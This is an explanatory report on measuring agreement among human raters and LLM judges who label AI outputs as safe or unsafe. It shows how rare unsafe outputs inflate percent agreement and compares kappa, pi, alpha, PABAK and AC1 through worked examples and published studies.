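# Is high agreement among human raters of AI outputs meaningful? Base rates, kappa and Cochran's Q

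## What does percent agreement measure, and how much of it comes from the base rate?

Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which people who label the same items separately give them the same labels. Doctors, psychologists and linguists have measured it for decades, because much of what they study (an abnormal scan, the point where a conversation changes topic) depends on somebody's judgment. AI safety researchers also depend on judgment when they ask raters whether a model's output is safe. They count how often the raters agree, and treat frequent agreement as a reason to trust the labels.

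How impressive the agreement count is depends on how many of the responses were unsafe, which the raters do not control. If nearly all of the responses were safe, raters will agree nearly all the time, even if each of them flags a small share at random.

An output is one model response, or one whole conversation, that raters label. Raters flag an output (1) if they think it is unsafe and pass it (0) if they think it is safe. Real labelling schemes often have more categories, but two are enough to show the problem with percent agreement. The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of outputs that are unsafe. In most studies nobody knows the base rate, so researchers have to use the flag rate, the share of labels that are flags, in its place.

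### What raters do, and what happens to their labels

Companies evaluate AI outputs on a large scale and contract out most of the work. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company engages workers through outside platforms for preference selection (picking the better of several responses), safety evaluation and adversarial testing, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people with one particular kind of access to the company's models generated those chats. Cox (2026) reported from leaked documents, in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, that OpenAI has people read users' real prompts to improve its models. Some judgments need specialists, and for OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025),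 psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to people in serious mental distress.

Developers feed some of these labels back into training, so that the model produces more of what raters preferred and less of what they flagged. They turn other labels into safety scores. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that safety evaluations inform decisions about whether a model is ready for release, which safeguards to release it with, and what the next round of safety training should work on. When Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a particular set of evaluations.

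Because human labelling is slow and expensive, researchers now also let a language model do most of it and use percent agreement with human labels to check this automated judge. A typical example is *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an evaluation of undesirable behaviour in AI models. Six annotators worked in three pairs, and each labelled 30 responses for violations of a rubric. The automated judge gave the same label as the annotator in 86.7% of comparisons, and the two people in a pair gave the same label in 88.9%. *EUDAIMONIA* concludes that the judge is about as consistent with people as people are with each other. This comparison uses human agreement as the standard, and whatever inflates human agreement will usually inflate the judge's figure as well.

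At best, high agreement among raters shows that their labels are reliable. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a 2008 survey of agreement measures by Artstein and Poesio, calls labels reliable if different people, working from the same guidelines, assign them consistently enough for the purpose of the study. It calls labels valid if they capture the truth about the thing labelled. Showing validity requires reliability, since raters who contradict each other cannot all be right, but reliability does not guarantee validity, because raters can share a prejudice.

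In safety labelling, raters who share a mistaken habit can agree with each other and still be wrong. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) compared human labels with those of three AI models that had read the same detailed written definitions. In 91 conversations, the human majority and the model majority disagreed about the user's intent. The paper attributes some of these disagreements to the annotators' tendency to file a conversation under one neighbouring category (Financial Harm, for instance) when the task was to judge it against the definition they had been given (Non-Violent Crime).

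Percent agreement does not establish even reliability. Two raters who pass every output without reading it agree 100% of the time, and a researcher who looks only at that number cannot tell that the outputs went unread.

### Three ways to count the same ratings

The calculations use an invented running example in which raters A, B and C each label the same 1,000 outputs.

| Who flagged the output | Outputs | Flags |
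|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 905 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 20 | 60 |
| A and B only | 5 | 10 |
| A and C only | 5 | 10 |
| B and C only | 5 | 10 |
| A only | 10 | 10 |
| B only | 10 | 10 |
| C only | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 150 |

A and B flag 40 outputs each and C flags 70, for a total of 150 flags among 3,000 labels, a flag rate of 5%. C may be stricter or more careless than the other two, but we can't tell which from the table.

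With two raters, the only sensible way to count agreement is to divide the number of outputs they labeled the same by the total number of outputs. For three or more raters, *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025), a guide for medical researchers, mentions three options: requiring everyone to agree, going by the majority, or averaging over pairs of raters.

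The strictest form of percent agreement counts only the outputs on which all three raters agree. They agree on the 905 outputs that none of them flagged and the 20 that all of them flagged, which is 925 of 1,000, or 92.5%.

Pairwise agreement compares the raters two at a time and averages the results. A and B differ on 30 outputs (the 10 that A alone flagged, the 10 that B alone flagged, and the 10 on which C sided with one of them against the other), so they agree on 97.0%. A and C differ on 60 outputs, as do B and C, so each of those pairs agrees on 94.0%. The average is 95.0%. Counting matching pairs of labels gives the same result. Each unanimous output has three matching pairs out of three and each split output has one, which gives 925 × 3 + 75 × 1 = 2,850 matching pairs out of 3,000. Pairwise agreement is the most common way to extend percent agreement beyond two raters, according to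 Vanbelle and colleagues, and "percent agreement" refers to it from here on.

Agreement with the majority is the share of labels that match the one most raters gave to that output. All three labels match on each of the 925 unanimous outputs, and two match on each of the 75 split outputs. That makes 925 × 3 + 75 × 2 = 2,925 matching labels out of 3,000, or 97.5%.

So the same ratings yield 92.5%, 95.0% or 97.5% agreement, depending on how agreement is measured. With three raters and two labels, any one of these figures is enough to calculate the other two. If s is the share of outputs on which the raters split, here 0.075, then unanimity is 1 − s, pairwise agreement is 1 − 2s/3, and agreement with the majority is 1 − s/3. The raters in a paper that reports 97.5% agreement may therefore be no more consistent than those in a paper that reports 92.5%.

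The majority measure gives the highest agreement figures. With two possible labels it can't fall below 50%, because the larger group always holds at least half of the raters. Carletta's *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* pointed this out to computational linguists in 1996. The minimum is higher for an odd number of raters. It is two-thirds for three raters, and four-sevenths, about 57%, for the seven in the 1993 study that Carletta was criticising. Pairwise agreement among three raters can drop to one-third.

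Pooling the raters also tends to raise agreement with an outside standard. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark whose labels come from a language model, had ten people check each sampled response. Individual annotations matched the benchmark's label 72.6% of the time, while the majority vote of the same ten people matched it 82.7% of the time, even though five-five ties counted as failures. Readers therefore need to know whether an agreement figure describes a single annotator or a panel.

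### How much agreement chance supplies

Now suppose that two raters never look at the outputs. Each has a biased coin that comes up "flag" with probability p, and each tosses it once per output without regard to what the other is doing. Both flag the same output with probability p × p. Both pass it with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p). They agree if either of these happens, so

chance agreement = p² + (1 − p)².

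If two raters independently flag the same share p of outputs, their expected agreement by chance is p² + (1 − p)². When p is one-half, this is 50%, the rate most people associate with guessing. As flags become rare, p² approaches 0 and (1 − p)² approaches 1, so expected chance agreement approaches 100%.

| Flag rate | Both flag | Both pass | Chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
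| 20% | 4% | 64% | 68% |
| 10% | 1% | 81% | 82% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 90.25% | 90.5% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 98.01% | 98.02% |

The formula also equals 1 − 2p(1 − p), so when flags are rare, two raters who flag independently at random disagree about twice as often as each of them flags. At a flag rate of 1%, they disagree about 2% of the time.

The 5% row is an old example, which Carletta used to argue that raw agreement figures can't be interpreted on their own. Artstein and Poesio pointed out that 90% observed agreement is slightly worse than chance when one label covers 95% of the cases. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures for language data, James (2026) still finds percent agreement useful as a baseline but warns that it can overestimate reliability when one label dominates.

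Flag rates in AI safety work can be far below five percent. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on Anthropic's test results for an earlier model, gives that model a score of 99.78% on requests that broke the company's rules. If raters had flagged the remaining 0.22% of responses, two raters flagging at random at the same rate would have agreed on 99.56% of them all. Those requests were harmful by design, and the relevant conversations are rarer in ordinary traffic. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Two raters who each flagged one output in 10,000 at random would agree 99.98% of the time.

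Against this background the running example looks less impressive. Its percent agreement is 95.0%, and coins with a 5% flag rate would have reached 90.5%. The raters beat the coins by 4.5 percentage points, out of the 9.5 points that were there to win. (Chance-corrected coefficients, of which kappa is the best known, turn this comparison into a single number.)

Rare flags also raise the other two measures, unanimity and agreement with the majority. Three raters who each independently flag 5% of outputs at random are unanimous on about 86% of outputs (0.95³ + 0.05³ = 0.8575). On the other 14.25%, two of the three still match the majority, so overall agreement with the majority is 1 − 0.1425/3, or about 95%, even though all three label at random.

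Unanimity also becomes less likely as raters are added, because each one might disagree with the rest. Five raters flagging at random at the same flag rate would be unanimous on about 77% of outputs and ten on about 60%, while chance pairwise agreement stays at 90.5% for any number of raters. Unanimity is therefore a poor basis for comparing studies with panels of different sizes.

Raters who agree on 95% of outputs may have judged them carefully, even if chance alone would produce similar agreement. Many safe outputs are plainly safe (a recipe, a corrected spreadsheet formula), and three people who pass one of these have usually read it and got it right. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from how often raters use each label, regardless of what the outputs contain. When observed agreement is close to that level, percent agreement alone cannot show whether the raters were careful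 or careless.

### Agreement about flags and agreement about passes

One remedy is to calculate agreement separately for each label. If one rater flagged an output, positive agreement is the chance that another rater flagged it too. Negative agreement is the corresponding chance for passes. Vanbelle and colleagues recommend these measures when the condition under study is rare, because agreement on its absence then dominates the overall figure.

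In the running example, the raters made 150 flags. Two other raters could have matched each flag, so there were 300 possible matches. On the 20 outputs that everybody flagged, each of the 60 flags has two matches, for a total of 120. On the 15 outputs with exactly two flags, each of the 30 flags has one match, for a total of 30. The lone flags have none. Positive agreement is therefore (120 + 30) / 300 = 0.50.

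The 2,850 pass labels give 5,700 opportunities for agreement. The outputs that nobody flagged account for 5,430 repeated passes, and the 60 outputs with one flag account for another 120. Negative agreement is therefore 5,550 / 5,700 = 0.97.

So a second rater, drawn at random from the other two, repeats a flag only half the time. This seems much less reassuring than the 95% agreement calculated from the same table. It is also an average over rather different raters. B repeated 25 of A's 40 flags, while A repeated only 25 of C's 70. In 60 of the 150 cases, neither of the other two raters repeated the flag.

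If raters each flagged 5% of outputs at random, independently of one another, their expected positive agreement would be 0.05 and their expected negative agreement 0.95. In the running example, agreement on passes is 0.97, barely above chance, but agreement on flags is 0.50, ten times chance. So the raters do respond to something in the outputs, and almost all of the evidence for this comes from their agreement on flags.

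Percent agreement is the average of positive and negative agreement, weighted by the flag rate and the pass rate: 0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.974 = 0.95. The flags contribute 2.5 percentage points to the total and the passes contribute 92.5. Suppose the 150 flags had landed on 150 different outputs, so that no two raters flagged the same one. Positive agreement would be zero, but percent agreement would still be 90.0%. At a flag rate of 5%, percent agreement can therefore range only from 90%, when raters never agree on which outputs are unsafe, to 100%, when they agree on every output.

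Positive agreement depends slightly on how the pairs of raters are combined. Calculating it for each pair and averaging the results gives 0.51 here, while pooling the counts first gives the 0.50 above. Vanbelle and colleagues favour pooling, partly because it allows a formula for confidence intervals. The choice of denominator changes the figure much more. Some studies take the outputs that at least one of two raters flagged and report the share that both flagged. This is the Jaccard coefficient, which is one-third in the running example. It contains the same information as positive agreement P, since it equals P / (2 − P), but a reader who mistakes one for the other will misjudge how much the raters agree.

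Gaps of this kind occur in real data. In *Clinicians’ Agreement on Extrapulmonary Radiographic Findings in Chest X-Rays*, doctors labeled X-ray images for abnormalities outside the lungs. Their average negative agreement was 0.97, the same as in the running example, but their average positive agreement was 0.25. The doctors were very consistent in reporting no abnormality, but when one did report a finding, a colleague usually had not.

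An example closer to AI safety comes from *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), in which one person labelled 105 responses to check automated labels. The person put 27 responses in "safe help", one of several categories, and the automated label matched on 5 of them (18.5%). The paper concludes that overall agreement does not show that every category is identified reliably. The percentage is rough because it comes from 27 cases and one rater, but sampling error can't plausibly explain agreement this low.

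### What happens when the model becomes safer

Safety training is supposed to make unsafe outputs rarer. When it works, the flag rate falls and chance agreement rises. Percent agreement can then rise too, even though the same people are rating outputs in the same way.

Suppose the developer of the model in the running example releases a new version, and A, B and C label 1,000 of its outputs. In the simplest case, every kind of flagged output becomes one-fifth as common. All three raters flag 4 outputs, each pair flags 1 that the third rater doesn't, and A, B and C flag 2, 2 and 8 alone. The flag rate falls from 5% to 1%, and percent agreement rises from 95.0% to 99.0%, but positive agreement stays at exactly 0.50.

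That case is probably too favorable, because some lone flags will be slips on harmless outputs, which a safer model would not prevent. If all 60 lone flags are instead slips that recur, and outputs with two or three flags become one-fifth as common as before, percent agreement still rises slightly, to 95.8%, but positive agreement falls to 0.19.

| | Flag rate | Chance agreement | Percent agreement | Positive agreement |
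|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 5.0% | 90.5% | 95.0% | 0.50 |
| Safer model, all flagged outputs rarer | 1.0% | 98.0% | 99.0% | 0.50 |
| Safer model, lone flags persist | 2.6% | 94.9% | 95.8% | 0.19 |

A company tracking percent agreement across releases would see an improvement in both cases. In the last row, when the first rater flags an output, 80% of the time the second rater does not.

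A rise in the base rate can lower percent agreement with no change in the raters. This could happen with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic found gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent predecessors. Test designers also raise the base rate on purpose. The clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time, but they were rating conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong. *BabelSafe* reached its 72.6% on responses that were deliberately close to the line between safe and unsafe. These figures are well below the 99.0% in the table above, but how far they exceed chance depends on the base rate. If the clinicians had called half of the responses undesirable, chance agreement would have been 50%, and 71% would be a respectable distance above it. If they had called a fifth of them undesirable, chance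 agreement would have been 68%, and 71% would be barely above it.

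## How do kappa and its rivals correct for chance?

In the running example, the raters won 4.5 of the 9.5 percentage points of agreement that chance had left to win, or 47.4%. Most chance-corrected coefficients come from this same division:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement here is percent agreement. A coefficient of 1 means the raters agreed on every output, 0 means they agreed exactly as often as chance predicts, and a negative value means they agreed less often than chance predicts.

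Nobody can observe chance agreement, because a table of labels shows which labels match but not which matches were lucky. To calculate the chance term, a researcher has to imagine raters who ignore the content of the outputs all or some of the time, and work out how often they would match. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, point out that the word "chance" can obscure this choice of imaginary raters. A coefficient of zero means that the real raters agreed as often as the imaginary ones, so its meaning depends on how the researcher imagined them. In the running example, the best-known coefficients range from 0.474 to 0.945 for the same 95.0% agreement.

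### Cohen's kappa, Scott's pi and Fleiss's kappa

Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, compares two raters and gives each imaginary rater a separate coin. Take raters A and C, who agree on 94.0% of outputs. A flags 4% of outputs and C flags 7%, so A's coin comes up "flag" 4% of the time and C's coin 7% of the time. The coins match with probability

0.04 × 0.07 + 0.96 × 0.93 = 0.8956,

and kappa is (0.94 − 0.8956) / (1 − 0.8956) = 0.425.

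Scott's pi is five years older than kappa and calculates chance agreement as if both raters flagged at random at the same rate, the pooled rate of the pair. A and C made 110 flags among their 2,000 labels, which is 5.5%, so chance agreement is 0.055² + 0.945² = 0.8961 and pi is 0.423.

Pooling never lowers chance agreement, so pi is never higher than kappa. With two labels, the gap between the two chance terms is half the squared difference in flag rates, which for A and C is 0.03² / 2, or 0.00045. A and B both flag 4% of outputs, so their kappa and pi are equal, at 0.609. Kappa and pi differ noticeably only when raters flag outputs at very different rates. If one rater flags 10% of outputs, and another flags all of those and a further 30% of outputs, they agree on 70%. Kappa is then 0.29 and pi is 0.20.

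Some statisticians have complained that kappa gives raters a higher score for having different habits. Artstein and Poesio reply that kappa and pi measure different things. Pi assesses the labelling procedure regardless of who carries it out, so a disagreement counts in full even if the only cause is that one rater is stricter than the other. This suits the usual way of building a large data set, in which several people label a small sample to test reliability and then each remaining item goes to just one person. If C is stricter than A, whether an output gets flagged will depend partly on which of them labels it.

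Kappa measures agreement between the particular people who did the labelling. Artstein and Poesio give the example of an investor who consults two analysts, an optimist who tends to recommend buying and a pessimist who tends to recommend selling. They will agree less often than a like-minded pair, but when they do, the investor has better reason to trust them. By the same reasoning, a flag from both a strict rater and a lenient one is better evidence than a flag from two strict raters.

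Fleiss extended Scott's pi to any number of raters in 1971. The pooled flag rate of A, B and C is 5%, so chance agreement is 90.5% and the coefficient is 0.474, the figure at the start of this section. Unfortunately, Fleiss called his coefficient kappa, so in studies with three or more raters, "kappa" often refers to this extension of pi.

The chance correction can also keep the raters' flag rates separate. Averaging Cohen's chance term over the three pairs gives 0.475 for the running example, while averaging the three pairwise kappas gives 0.487. Cohen's kappa is 0.609 for A and B but only 0.425 for either of them with C, a difference that the average doesn't show. Pooling the flag rates in the chance term matters less as the number of raters grows. In a study with 18 raters, Artstein and Poesio found that the two methods never differed beyond the third decimal place.

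### Krippendorff's alpha

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines alpha as 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. This rearranges the earlier formula, and the imaginary raters are almost the same as Scott's and Fleiss's.

Chance disagreement is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the running example's 3,000 will differ. For Fleiss's kappa, the first label is put back before the second is drawn, whereas for alpha it is left out. If the first label is a flag, 2,850 of the remaining 2,999 are passes, so leaving it out makes the second label slightly more likely to differ. This raises chance disagreement from 0.09500 to 0.09503, giving an alpha of 0.4739, compared with 0.4737 for Fleiss's kappa.

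The correction matters when there are few labels. If n is the number of labels, then

alpha = pi + (1 − pi) / n,

where pi stands for Scott's coefficient or, with more than two raters, Fleiss's. Krippendorff gives the example of two observers, Meg and Owen, who each sort ten items into two categories and disagree about four of them. One category accounts for 6 of their 20 labels. Alpha is 0.095, twice as high as pi, which is 0.048. Both are so close to zero that nobody should rely on labels like these, but the example does show that alpha and pi can part in a small pilot study. It also shows that alpha is not the same as Cohen's kappa, which is 0.091 for Meg and Owen. (James describes the two as mathematically equivalent when two people label every item, which is a mistake.)

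Researchers mostly choose alpha because it can handle missing labels. Fleiss's kappa requires the same number of labels for every output, but on large projects raters fall ill, run out of time or skip items. Krippendorff's alpha includes every item with at least two labels and weights each item by its number of labels. It excludes items with a single label because there is nothing to compare that label with. In another of Krippendorff's examples, four observers label 12 items, but 7 of the 48 possible labels are missing and one of the remaining 41 is the only label for its item. Alpha for the other 40 labels is 0.743.

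Alpha can also give partial credit for near misses, which is useful if raters score severity from 1 to 5. This requires choosing how much each mismatch counts, and the choice affects the result. In Krippendorff's example, where the 40 labels are numbers from 1 to 5, alpha is 0.743 if every mismatch counts equally, 0.815 if the numbers are treated as ranks, and 0.849 if they are treated as points on an evenly spaced scale. The choice does not arise when there are only two labels, flag and pass.

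### Bennett's S and PABAK

All of the coefficients so far take the imaginary raters' habits from the real ones. If the real raters flag 5% of outputs, the coins do too. Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S (1954) ignores the labels and gives each option the same probability. With two labels, the imaginary raters toss fair coins and match half the time. The coefficient is then

(percent agreement − 0.5) / 0.5 = 2 × percent agreement − 1,

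which for the running example is 0.90. Safety and medical researchers are more likely to meet it under the name PABAK, for prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, which Byrt, Bishop and Carlin introduced in 1993. *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a textbook chapter, lists six other people or teams, Bennett's among them, who arrived at the same coefficient independently between 1945 and 1981 and gave it different names.

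For two labels, PABAK is percent agreement on a different scale, so it adds no information. Two raters who each flag 5% of outputs at random agree on 90.5% of them, and their PABAK is 0.81.

Scott objected in 1955 that researchers could raise S by adding labels that nobody uses. If the instructions in the running example had offered a third option, "can't tell", that no rater chose, the ratings would be identical, but chance agreement would fall to one-third and S would rise to 0.925. With ten options, eight of them unused, S would be 0.944. *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings* dismisses the objection, arguing that adding dummy labels to raise a score is malpractice and that no formula can fix it. I don't think this settles the matter, because honest researchers also write long lists of harm categories and then find that raters hardly use some of them.

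### Gwet's AC1

Kappa, pi and alpha calculate chance agreement as if raters guessed on every output. In *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008), Gwet argues that raters recognise most items and guess only on the hard ones, so only some of their matches can be due to chance.

In Gwet's model, a rater who is sure of an item labels it correctly, and a rater who is unsure tosses a fair coin. A match counts as chance if at least one of the two raters was guessing. Chance agreement is therefore the product of two probabilities:

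chance agreement = P(at least one rater guesses) × P(they match, if at least one guesses).

The probability of a match is one-half, because a fair coin matches any label half the time. The probability that somebody guesses is harder to find, since guesses look like any other label. Gwet estimates it from how evenly the labels divide. If p is the flag rate, the variance of a single label is p(1 − p). Were every label a coin toss, p would be one-half and the variance would reach its maximum of one-quarter. Gwet divides the actual variance by this maximum, which gives 4p(1 − p), and uses the result as the probability that at least one rater guesses. Half of that is the chance term of AC1:

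chance agreement = 2p(1 − p).

In the running example, 4 × 0.05 × 0.95 is 0.19, so under the model at least one rater in any given pair is guessing on 19% of outputs. Chance agreement is half of this, 9.5%, and AC1 is (0.95 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.945.

The weak step is inferring the amount of guessing from the variance, which Gwet presents as an approximation. It is exact when no output is truly unsafe. Every flag is then a wrong guess, and since guesses are right half the time, a rater with flag rate p must have guessed on 2p of the outputs. The probability that at least one of two such raters guesses on a given output is 1 − (1 − 2p)², which equals 4p(1 − p).

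The approximation is least accurate when half of the outputs are unsafe. Raters who never guess would then flag half of them, but the formula would treat every output as a guess. Gwet's own analysis also shows that AC1 underestimates the model's true reliability most when the base rate is near 50%, and that the error shrinks as one label becomes rare.

Gwet also tested AC1 on simulated raters, with one category covering 95% of the items. AC1 was on average within 1% of the true value when both raters guessed 5% of the time, and within about 2% when one of them guessed 20% of the time. Cohen's kappa was 32% to 60% too low. However, the simulated raters guessed exactly as the model describes, so the simulation shows that AC1 measures what Gwet defined but doesn't show whether people who label outputs behave like that.

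The labels alone may not be enough to show which coefficient is appropriate. Suppose two raters each flag 5% of outputs, independently, and agree on 90.5%. Kappa is then zero and AC1 is 0.895. The raters may have flagged at random without reading anything, in which case zero seems right. Or all of the outputs may be safe, and each rater may have correctly passed 90% of them and tossed a fair coin for the other 10%, which would again produce a flag rate of 5%. If each rater's uncertain 10% is independent of the other's, both explanations predict the same proportions in the agreement table, however many outputs the raters label. Menzner and Leidner warn that AC1 and PABAK can both be positive when raters label independently at random, and treat this as a property of the models behind these coefficients rather than evidence for or against the raters.

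### The coefficients side by side

| Coefficient | How the imaginary raters label | Chance agreement, all three raters | Value, all three raters | Value, A and C only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa (chance term averaged over pairs) | Each tosses a coin with that rater's own flag rate | 90.5% | 0.475 | 0.425 |
| Scott's pi, Fleiss's kappa | All toss coins with the pooled flag rate | 90.5% | 0.474 | 0.423 |
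| Krippendorff's alpha | They draw from the pooled labels without putting any back | 90.5% | 0.474 | 0.423 |
| Bennett's S, PABAK | All toss fair coins | 50.0% | 0.900 | 0.880 |
| AC1 | They toss fair coins, but only when unsure | 9.5% | 0.945 | 0.933 |

Researchers have argued at length about whether to pool the raters' flag rates, and in this table it changes the third decimal place. Whether the imaginary raters share the real ones' preference for "safe" changes the result by more than 0.4. With two labels, the chance terms of Fleiss's kappa and AC1 always add up to 1, so the rarer flags become, the further apart they move. If half of the labels had been flags and the raters had still agreed on 95% of outputs, every coefficient in the table would have been about 0.90. (Whether kappa is too harsh when flags are rare is a long-running dispute.)

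### What counts as a good score

Researchers often translate a coefficient into words, and the most popular scale for this comes from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). On this scale, agreement is "almost perfect" if kappa is above 0.80, "substantial" above 0.60, "moderate" above 0.40 and "fair" above 0.20. Anything lower is "slight", or "poor" if kappa is negative.

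Landis and Koch called the divisions in their kappa scale "clearly arbitrary" and wrote them to help discuss one example. In it, two neurologists, one from Winnipeg and one from New Orleans, reviewed the records of patients who might have multiple sclerosis. They chose among four diagnoses, from certain to doubtful, and agreed on 43% of the 149 Winnipeg patients and 48% of the 69 New Orleans patients. Cohen's kappa was 0.21 for the Winnipeg patients and 0.30 for the New Orleans patients, both "fair" on the scale.

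The scale had still become a standard for interpreting kappa by the end of the century, according to *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, 1999). Banerjee and colleagues offer different bands, with agreement beyond chance poor below about 0.40 and excellent above about 0.75. The neurologists' agreement was poor by these bands.

Computational linguists mostly use a stricter rule, which accepts labels if the coefficient is above 0.80 and allows tentative conclusions between 0.67 and 0.80. The rule comes from a 1980 textbook by Krippendorff. Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), trace the 0.80 to his work on content analysis, the systematic coding of texts and broadcasts. He had noticed that correlations between two hand-coded variables tended not to be significant when alpha was below 0.80. Carletta brought the rule to computational linguistics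 in 1996 and applied it to kappa, assuming that the two coefficients were similar enough. Artstein and Poesio report that Krippendorff was cautious about the 0.67 from the start and later described even 0.80 as "a pretty low standard".

People who train classifiers on the labels have a different problem from content analysts, and Reidsma and Carletta showed in a simulation that a kappa of 0.80 does not protect them from it. They added errors to correct labels and trained a neural network on the result. When the errors were random, the network learned to ignore them, even at low values of kappa. When the simulated rater overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too. The test labels contained the same mistake, so the network's measured accuracy was too high, in some cases even with kappa above 0.80.

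These cut-offs don't transfer between coefficients. Agreement in the running example is "moderate" by Fleiss's kappa and "almost perfect" by PABAK or AC1, while its alpha of 0.474 is far below the level Krippendorff requires for even tentative conclusions. Yet *Benchmarking Inter-Rater Reliability Coefficients*, another textbook chapter, observes that researchers often apply scales designed for kappa to other coefficients. On such a scale, two raters who each flag 5% of outputs at random would have "almost perfect" agreement by both PABAK (0.81) and AC1 (0.895).

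The number of items matters too. According to the same chapter, a coefficient of 0.50, "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale, may be acceptable if three raters sorted 25 items into four categories, but it is not significantly different from zero if two raters sorted ten items into two categories.

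## Why can kappa be low when raters nearly always agree, and is that a fault?

In the running example, the raters agree on 95.0% of outputs, but their Fleiss's kappa is only 0.474. Published studies contain much wider gaps, including cases where raters agree on nine items out of ten but kappa is slightly below zero. Some statisticians conclude that kappa fails when one label is rare, and recommend AC1 or PABAK instead. Others reply that kappa is low in such studies because the raters have given little evidence that they can tell the two kinds of item apart.

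### Two paradoxes from 1990

The dispute took shape in 1990, when Feinstein and Cicchetti described two paradoxes of kappa. The first is that raters can agree on most items and still have a low kappa if both use one label much more than the other. Gwet (2002), in *Inter-Rater Reliability*, illustrates this with two invented studies of 100 subjects each. This report renames Gwet's plus and minus labels "pass" and "flag".

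| | Even labels: B flags | Even labels: B passes | Rare flags: B flags | Rare flags: B passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 40 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A passes | 10 | 40 | 10 | 70 |

Each pair of raters agrees on 80 outputs and disagrees on 20. In the first study, each rater flags half of the outputs, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.60. In the second, each rater flags a fifth, which raises chance agreement to 68% and lowers kappa to 0.375. Raters who flagged outputs at random at these rates would be expected to disagree on 50 outputs in the first study and 32 in the second, so 20 disagreements is a much larger improvement over chance in the first.

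The second paradox is that when two pairs of raters agree equally often, the pair with more similar flag rates can have the lower kappa. This is why some complain that raters can get a higher kappa by flagging at different rates.

| | Similar habits: B flags | Similar habits: B passes | Opposite habits: B flags | Opposite habits: B passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 15 | 25 | 35 | 5 |
| A passes | 15 | 45 | 35 | 25 |

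Agreement is 60% in both studies. In the first, A flags 40 outputs, B flags 30, and kappa is 0.13. In the second, A flags 40, B flags 70, and kappa is 0.26. Gwet thinks most researchers would want the first pair to score higher. *On Marginal Dependencies of the 2 × 2 Kappa* explains that the first pair scores lower because raters who flag outputs at similar rates usually match more often by chance, so the same observed agreement exceeds chance agreement by less.

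One formula covers both paradoxes. Byrt, Bishop and Carlin, who introduced PABAK, also defined two indices. According to Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, they wanted researchers to report both alongside kappa. The prevalence index (PI) is the difference between the share of outputs that both raters pass and the share that both flag. The bias index (BI) is the difference between the two raters' flag rates. A little algebra then gives

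kappa = (PABAK − PI² + BI²) / (1 − PI² + BI²).

If agreement stays the same, a larger prevalence index lowers kappa (the first paradox) and a larger bias index raises it (the second). Between the two studies in Gwet's second pair, the prevalence index falls from 0.3 to 0.1 and the bias index rises from 0.1 to 0.3.

Safety researchers will encounter the first paradox, but the second hardly matters for safety labels, because two raters who both flag rarely cannot have very different flag rates. In the running example, A and C have a prevalence index of 0.89 and a bias index of 0.03. If A had flagged 15 more outputs and C 15 fewer, with agreement still at 94.0%, their kappa would have fallen only from 0.425 to 0.423.

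### When one rater never flags

In the extreme case, one rater gives every item the same label. This happened in the evaluation of ragR, a software package for building and testing systems that answer questions from documents. Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked two people whether passages retrieved from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* supported each of 30 statements. One marked all 30 as supported and the other marked 29. They agreed on 96.7% of the statements and AC1 was 0.966, but kappa was 0.

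Kappa had to be 0, whatever the second person did. If A passes everything, A and B agree exactly when B passes, so their agreement equals B's pass rate. Chance agreement also equals B's pass rate, because it is calculated using A's pass rate of 100%, so the difference is zero. Kappa would have been 0 whether B was an expert who correctly rejected 15 statements or somebody who rejected 15 at random. If both raters pass everything, the formula becomes 0/0 and kappa is undefined. A zero of this kind doesn't measure either rater's skill, and Rehman and colleagues are right to set it aside.

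They also report a low kappa that is harder to dismiss. In another experiment, the same two people and a language model each judged whether the retrieved text supported 175 statements from a system's answers. Nearly all the statements were supported.

| | Percent agreement | AC1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two people with each other | 95.4% | 0.948 | 0.615 |
| The judge with the people, on average | 93.1% | 0.926 | −0.010 |

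Rehman and colleagues call the judge's percent agreement and AC1 very strong, and attribute its low kappa to the scarcity of unsupported statements. They add that the judge and the annotators seldom marked the same statements as unsupported. But unsupported statements were just as scarce for the two human annotators, who rated the same 175 statements and had a kappa of 0.615. The published figures are what would result if one person had marked 7 statements as unsupported, the other had marked those 7 and 8 more, and the judge had marked only one, which neither person had marked. Such a judge would be useless for finding unsupported statements, yet its percent agreement and AC1 are only about two points lower than those between the two people. Its kappa is far lower than theirs.

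### Kappa from the base rate and the raters' accuracy

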